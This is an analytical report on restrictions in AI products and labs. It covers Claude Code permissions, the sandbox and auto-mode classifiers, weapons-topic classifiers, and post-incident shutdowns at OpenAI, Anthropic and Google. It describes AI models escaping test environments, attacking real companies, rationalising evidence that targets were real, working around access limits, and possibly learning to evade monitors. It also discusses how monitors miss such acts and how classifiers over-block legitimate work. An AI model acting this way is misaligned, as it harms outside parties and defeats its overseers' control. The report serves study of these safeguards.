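Anthropic has published figures on two kinds of restriction in its own products: the tool permissions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and the classifiers that block dangerous subjects. The figures come from real use on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment, but Anthropic, which sells the products, took most of the measurements itself.

### Permission prompts that users nearly always approve

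Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the prompts fail, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were safe. The more important measure is how often people refuse dangerous commands, which Anthropic paid a research vendor to test. The vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which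 may have made them careless, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them.

An approval prompt is a weak restriction because the user can still allow the action, so how well it protects depends on how closely the user pays attention. At the testers' rate, prompts would stop about one dangerous command in seven. Users do exercise judgement when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge than single commands.

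By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Replacing questions with a boundary

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that the company added to Claude Code in October 2025. The agent's commands can change files only in the current project folder, and can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's passwords, and one that could change any file could alter the system to get network access.

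The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the same post. Users see fewer prompts because they decide once which folder and which addresses the agent may use, and don't have to judge each command inside that boundary. The boundary is also safer than a prompt because the operating system enforces it equally strictly on every command and on any program a command starts. However, the 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or how many tasks it broke.

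A sandbox takes work to maintain because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. It can also leave gaps. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools, and that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along network routes that the rules permitted.

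### A classifier in place of the user

For tasks that need access outside a sandbox, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a language model instead of the user reviews the agent's actions. It became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. For other actions, a fast check approves or blocks them, leaning towards blocking. If it objects, a second check reasons about the action before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

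The second check makes the system much less disruptive and somewhat less safe. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones from real sessions. With both checks, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

Other tests gave very different miss rates. The table includes one by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and ETH Zurich, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

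| Test cases | Who ran the test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | Anthropic | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | Anthropic and a vendor | 11% | – |
| Artificial attacks placed in coding sessions, after fixes | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% | – |
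| 253 actions in server-administration tasks | HKUST and ETH Zurich | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. It also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

Auto mode did best when the command itself was plainly dangerous. The university researchers varied how precisely the user specified the task and how much an error could affect, so the classifier often had to infer what the user had authorised. Most of the misses Anthropic examined also came from misjudging authorisation. The classifier identified the danger but took something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for a drastic step. The university figure also covers the whole system, so it can include harmful actions that never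 reached the classifier.

This weakness matters for the office agent because its wrong payments look like authorised ones. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not what the agent has read, to protect it from hostile text. A classifier built this way would receive the instruction to pay an invoice and the payment to an account, but not the invoice itself, so it could not detect a wrong account number. A check against a supplier register could detect the error.

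Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But the comparison doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the rate of serious harm among all sessions would be slightly higher with auto mode (0.072%) than with manual approval (0.063%). Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

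The figures on usefulness have the same problem. Users of auto mode on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The first figure may partly reflect who adopted auto mode, and the second follows fairly directly from removing the prompts.

At Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode stops actions it should stop without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

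### Classifiers that close a subject

Capability gating often uses classifiers too, but they look for a forbidden subject rather than a dangerous action. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates thousands of examples of both, which the developers use to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any word.

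The first prototype was very hard to get past but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to evade a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. With the broader constitution covering all four types of weapon, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends heavily on how much the classifiers cover.

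In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by screening in two stages. A small probe reads the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway, and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers screened conversations without affecting them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to computation.

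The savings in computation are much better established than the reduction in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, a nearly eightfold drop. But their own implementation of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs flagged less than 0.04%.

A rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 queries, but the refusals aren't spread evenly. If questions about chemistry and biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of those questions. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

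Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detected any of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users lose less from a fallback than from a refusal, because they still get the weaker model's answer.

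The average again obscures a much larger effect on one group, in this case people with biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. This suggests that Anthropic later judged the great majority of the biology queries blocked at launch safe to answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

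### Access for approved users

Restricting cybersecurity requests by subject is difficult because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. In April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude blocked their legitimate work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that after the system classified one message as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to restart their sessions.

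For ordinary users of Fable 5, Anthropic aims to allow secure coding, log analysis and fixing known flaws. It blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, to catch more dangerous requests.

Approved users can do more, though not with Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access to other Claude models, under rules from October 2026:

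| Level | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews take longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

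These rules exclude some legitimate users. A self-employed penetration tester who applies as an individual can get only Defense access. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Even approved users may run into blocks on work their level allows.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. At the time of GPT-5.5, it offered verified defenders the ordinary model with more precise safeguards, and offered a smaller group a specialised model for penetration testing. Approved customers could use either model only for internal work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

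Neither company gives a rejection rate in its programme rules, and such a rate wouldn't count people who never apply because they lack the documents or can't wait. Anthropic has tried to reach some of them by restricting the output instead of the user. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scheme in which business customers can have Anthropic's strongest model scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give the model their own instructions.

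### Gates built after a failure

Anthropic built the biology and cybersecurity gates because it considered the capabilities dangerous. It knew which subjects to restrict, and the models were working as designed when they answered questions about them. The gates show the downsides of restricting a subject, but not whether a gate would contain an undiagnosed failure, which may appear in any subject, even when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

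In June 2026, Anthropic tightened a gate after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its classifiers. Anthropic knew exactly which technique it had to block. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. It doesn't give the size of that increase. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers reported that even a search for unused lines of code, or words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in their files, could trigger a switch to the older model. The benefit of the change may have been small, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

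Both laboratories have also restricted their own research systems after incidents they had not fully explained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative monitor that can pause a model's work, but does not report its false-alarm rate.

Auto mode comes closer to what an operator needs after an undiagnosed failure. Anthropic designed it partly around its own log of incidents, in which agents deleted shared work or tried to change a live database. Its engineers list four reasons why an agent might act dangerously: too much initiative, an honest mistake, hostile instructions, or a goal of its own. Auto mode's classifier blocks the action in all four cases. In one session at Anthropic, it stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. But Anthropic hasn't reported the comparison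 an operator would want, a trial in which one recurring, unexplained fault continued with and without auto mode.

### What the figures leave out

Companies choose which measurements to publish, and often publish them while promoting a product. The study of 1,053 testers appeared in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic has also published unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate, which it called "the honest number". But outsiders can't easily check its figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because its safeguards blocked some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

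Users' responses to restrictions also change the figures. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions trigger a fallback, all of them from biologists, and half of those biologists move to another company's model. The fallback rate drops from 4% to about 2%, although the classifier hasn't improved and the lost work has grown. Users don't notice a shadow deployment, so it avoids this problem but can't measure how they would react to a restriction.

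Prevented harm is the hardest quantity to measure. Stripe can let a few suspicious payments through to see whether they are fraudulent, but no responsible company would release weapons instructions to see how people use them. Coding agents are easier to study. An operator could estimate how many blocks were justified by running a sample of the blocked commands in a disposable copy of the system and recording the damage.

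## Case reports: restrictions imposed after failures

Most of the experiments and product figures concern dangers that somebody had foreseen. In a few public cases, a company restricted a system after it failed, often before anyone could fully explain why. One case began in 2015 with a photo app. In the others, from the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own research systems.

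### Google Photos and the gorilla label

In May 2015, Google released a photo app that labelled pictures by what they showed. A few months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, Google blamed the error on having too few photos of Black people in its training data. Google promised to work on recognising dark-skinned faces and removed the gorilla label in the meantime.

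The label was still missing eight years later. In 2023 the New York Times searched 44 images in the app. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas. Searches for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys also failed, although some of the photos showed primates.

Google had therefore blocked more than the label that caused the scandal. This was sensible, because software that labels a person "gorilla" might also label them "chimpanzee", which would be just as insulting. Users lost only the ability to search for a few animals. But the block only stops the app from using certain words. If the software still recognises dark-skinned faces poorly, it can make other mistakes about the same people.

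A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". A better model might not change that judgement. If the app labelled a billion photos of people and a retrained version made the old mistake once in a million photos, it would still apply the insulting label 1,000 times, while few users would notice that they could search for gorillas again. A restriction can easily become permanent when it inconveniences so few users.

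The New York Times found a similar gap in Apple Photos, which could not find most primates. The app returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape. PetaPixel suggests that Apple had also blocked the labels to avoid insulting people, but Apple declined to comment.

### OpenAI's research clusters

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), summarising OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, reports that the models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached Hugging Face's live systems.

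OpenAI therefore knew how the models had escaped but had not yet published an account of why. It was still preparing its technical report on the incident on August 18, when it described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on its research computing clusters if a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This restriction didn't depend on any theory about the models' motives. It blocked the means by which they had done harm, but also stopped legitimate research that needed the same means.

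OpenAI fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. It then reviewed each workload, such as a training run or an evaluation, to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

Under the new standard, code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also added controls between risky workloads and the internet. The software may have other unknown flaws, but the controls are designed to ensure that a model that breaks into one workload or supporting service still has to get past another barrier to get out.

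OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum of money or length of delay. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20% of the computation used to run the monitored models. That overhead is close to that of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and far above that of the later version. OpenAI's system has a broader job because it must look for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour throughout long sessions. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and send suspicious cases to larger systems, which examine the model's tool calls and available reasoning.

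OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these the most dangerous. It did not monitor every run that used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability level.

Monitoring cannot replace a network block when harm can happen before anyone responds. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, described below, a malicious software package was public for about as long, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

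Some of OpenAI's restrictions had a second cause. On August 7 the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of cybersecurity capability defined as critical in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The reported delays therefore can't all be attributed to containing the July failure.

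By August 18 OpenAI had resumed the training it had paused for two weeks, but a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research had priority in the move. The waiting workloads could restart once their systems met the new standard, which engineers can check without explaining the models' behaviour. OpenAI's condition for its largest run was more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests. This is harder to judge because a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

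### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for unexpected internet access. It found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth among records that the first search had missed. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

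| Claude model | Harm | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had tried to abort the task but could not |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of live data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package, then used credentials from a system that ran it to enter a security company's database | No |
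| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that its target was real |

Anthropic imposed its first restriction before it had a clear account of the failure. It began the search on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

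On July 30, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because their instructions had led them to believe everything was simulated. It suggested that a simple fix might help, because Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

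Anthropic revised this view on September 9. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

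A company that had relied on the July explanation might have rewritten the prompts and resumed testing, which would have been a poor defence against a model that explains away evidence. Cutting the network connection works under either explanation. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### How Anthropic reopened its tests and training

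Anthropic restarted its internal cybersecurity evaluations after a brief pause. It paused external evaluations for roughly a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), which cites Reuters. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks.

On August 31, Anthropic set out new terms that the external testers had to accept. A cybersecurity evaluation should run in a sandbox with no internet access unless both sides agree otherwise, and the tester should verify this every time. Before starting, the tester should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. The tester should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an impossible task gives a model more reason to look for one outside the exercise.

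The terms also change how testers describe the limits. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because only the first remains correct if the sandbox leaks. In the July incidents, the second statement was false, which gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves much less time for harm than OpenAI's alert system, but it works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

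Using a classifier during training creates a further problem. If the model loses reward when it is caught, it may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the action. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the classifier so as not to encourage evasion, but doesn't explain how. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them, and others until a better classifier was available.

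Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the work it lost. Part of the loss was information about safety, because developers use these evaluations to decide which safeguards a new model needs. During the pause, outside testers could not help find dangerous cyber capabilities in unreleased models. In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions for each team's return. That disruption was larger, but it shouldn't be counted in the loss because it began before anyone had discovered the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes those conditions and the later pauses, and reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development altogether.

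Anthropic tested its safeguards on the records of the three main incidents to estimate the remaining risk. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three attacks, and the auto mode classifiers would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. A network block doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't take the model's reasoning as input.

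These tests used attacks that Anthropic already knew about, so they may overstate how well the monitors would handle a new one. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records from a much wider range of work. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as severe as the four. On August 31, Anthropic reported that a separate check of recent internal evaluations had found that unreleased models had exploited faulty sandbox settings, without harming any outside system.

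Anthropic reopened the tests because it had added controls. On August 31 it was still investigating why the models had acted as they did, and wrote that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". The company continued to work on training while the controls were in place, much like the office company in the earlier plan, which restricts its agent during retraining. But Anthropic resumed most of the work before it knew whether retraining had succeeded, and relied on the controls to contain whatever fault remained.

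The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had to change its practice. It had deliberately turned on internet access for its test of Mythos 5, in which the model took unsanctioned actions. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is. Because the actions affected real people and organisations, better sandbox settings alone would not have been enough, and somebody had to decide that the realism of a live connection was no longer worth the risk.

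### Turning off the internet for every internal evaluation

The July restrictions focused on cybersecurity tests and risky training. In October, Anthropic disclosed problems in other kinds of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
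- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around limits in the model's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company judged that the effects were minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

The most widely reported case happened on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later.

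Pausing cybersecurity evaluations a week earlier would not have prevented the false tip, because nobody had asked Haiku to attack anything. In its September assessment, Anthropic had judged the more severe misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude has no instruction to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were milder, so they don't contradict that judgement, but they do show that a boundary based on the first known incidents had left out other harmful actions.

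Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The term groups the cases by what the model did and doesn't explain why. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The restriction applies to evaluations on every subject, so Anthropic doesn't have to predict which one will go wrong next. However, the announced restriction covers only evaluations, and Anthropic also disclosed problems in internal use. Staff who use an agent with web access for their own work could still encounter the same fault.

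The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says Anthropic will restore access when it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) puts this more strongly, saying the company must be able to guarantee control. Neither version gives a failure rate, a number of clean runs or a date. The August terms for external testers were much more precise, because a tester can check whether a sandbox is closed, but confidence in an agent requires a judgement. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Anthropic had restored access.

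Agents are less useful without the internet, which is the obvious objection to cutting off their access. For example, they can't compare suppliers' prices or fill in a customer's form on a website. Сизов reports that Anthropic still considers its alignment training insufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer, and points out that these skills are central to the company's case for agents in professional work.

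This restriction applies only to Anthropic's evaluations, so customers still have those abilities, but it makes the company's tests less realistic. Anthropic can use recorded or simulated websites, though a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently on a real site. If Anthropic releases a model it has never tested on live websites, customers may be the first to discover how it behaves there. Anthropic had already called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

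A narrower restriction, such as letting an agent read live pages but not submit forms or log in, might preserve some of that realism. This would have stopped the false tip, but on some websites just opening a link changes something, and an agent can exploit a software flaw through an ordinary request. The engineers would need a reliable way to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, which is difficult on the open web. Cutting off all access avoids that problem but makes the tests less realistic.

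### The cases compared

| Case | Known about the cause when the restriction began | What the company closed | What it lost | What could still go wrong | Whether the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | A suspected gap in the training data | The gorilla label, and later searches for other primates | Searches for a few animals | Other errors in recognising people | Still in place in 2023 |
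| OpenAI, July 2026 | How the models escaped, with no published account of why | Runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Research time, plus about 20% more computation for monitored models | Harm before staff respond to an alert | Gradually, as workloads met a new security standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Signs of unexpected internet access | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training | Weeks of testing and training | Attacks that the monitors miss | Mostly by the end of August, after new controls |
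| Anthropic, October 2026 | A pattern of working around obstacles | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Realistic tests of web agents | The same behaviour in internal use and products | No announced return by early December |

These few cases became public because they attracted attention or because a company chose to disclose them. An office that blocks a faulty payment tool on Monday and repairs it by Friday has no reason to publish a report. Restrictions that failed without attracting attention are missing too. The cases therefore can't show how often restrictions work or how long they usually last.

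The companies also wrote most of the accounts of their own failures, and those accounts can change. Anthropic at first blamed mainly its test setup, but within six weeks it identified two faults in its models. Google's explanation of its labelling error is even harder to assess, because the label was absent for a long time and users couldn't see whether better training had corrected the error.

None of the companies kept a comparison group, understandably, since that would have meant leaving some dangerous tests connected to the internet. Without one, a lack of new incidents during a pause is by itself weak evidence that the restriction worked. Anthropic found four severe incidents between January and July 2026, or about one every seven or eight weeks. If such incidents occurred at random at that rate, more than half of months would have none even without a restriction.

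The laboratories also changed several things at once. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, expanded its monitoring and applied more alignment training. Anthropic added classifiers and rewrote its rules for testers while it worked on new training environments. If their next models cause fewer incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the improvement came from the restrictions rather than retraining.
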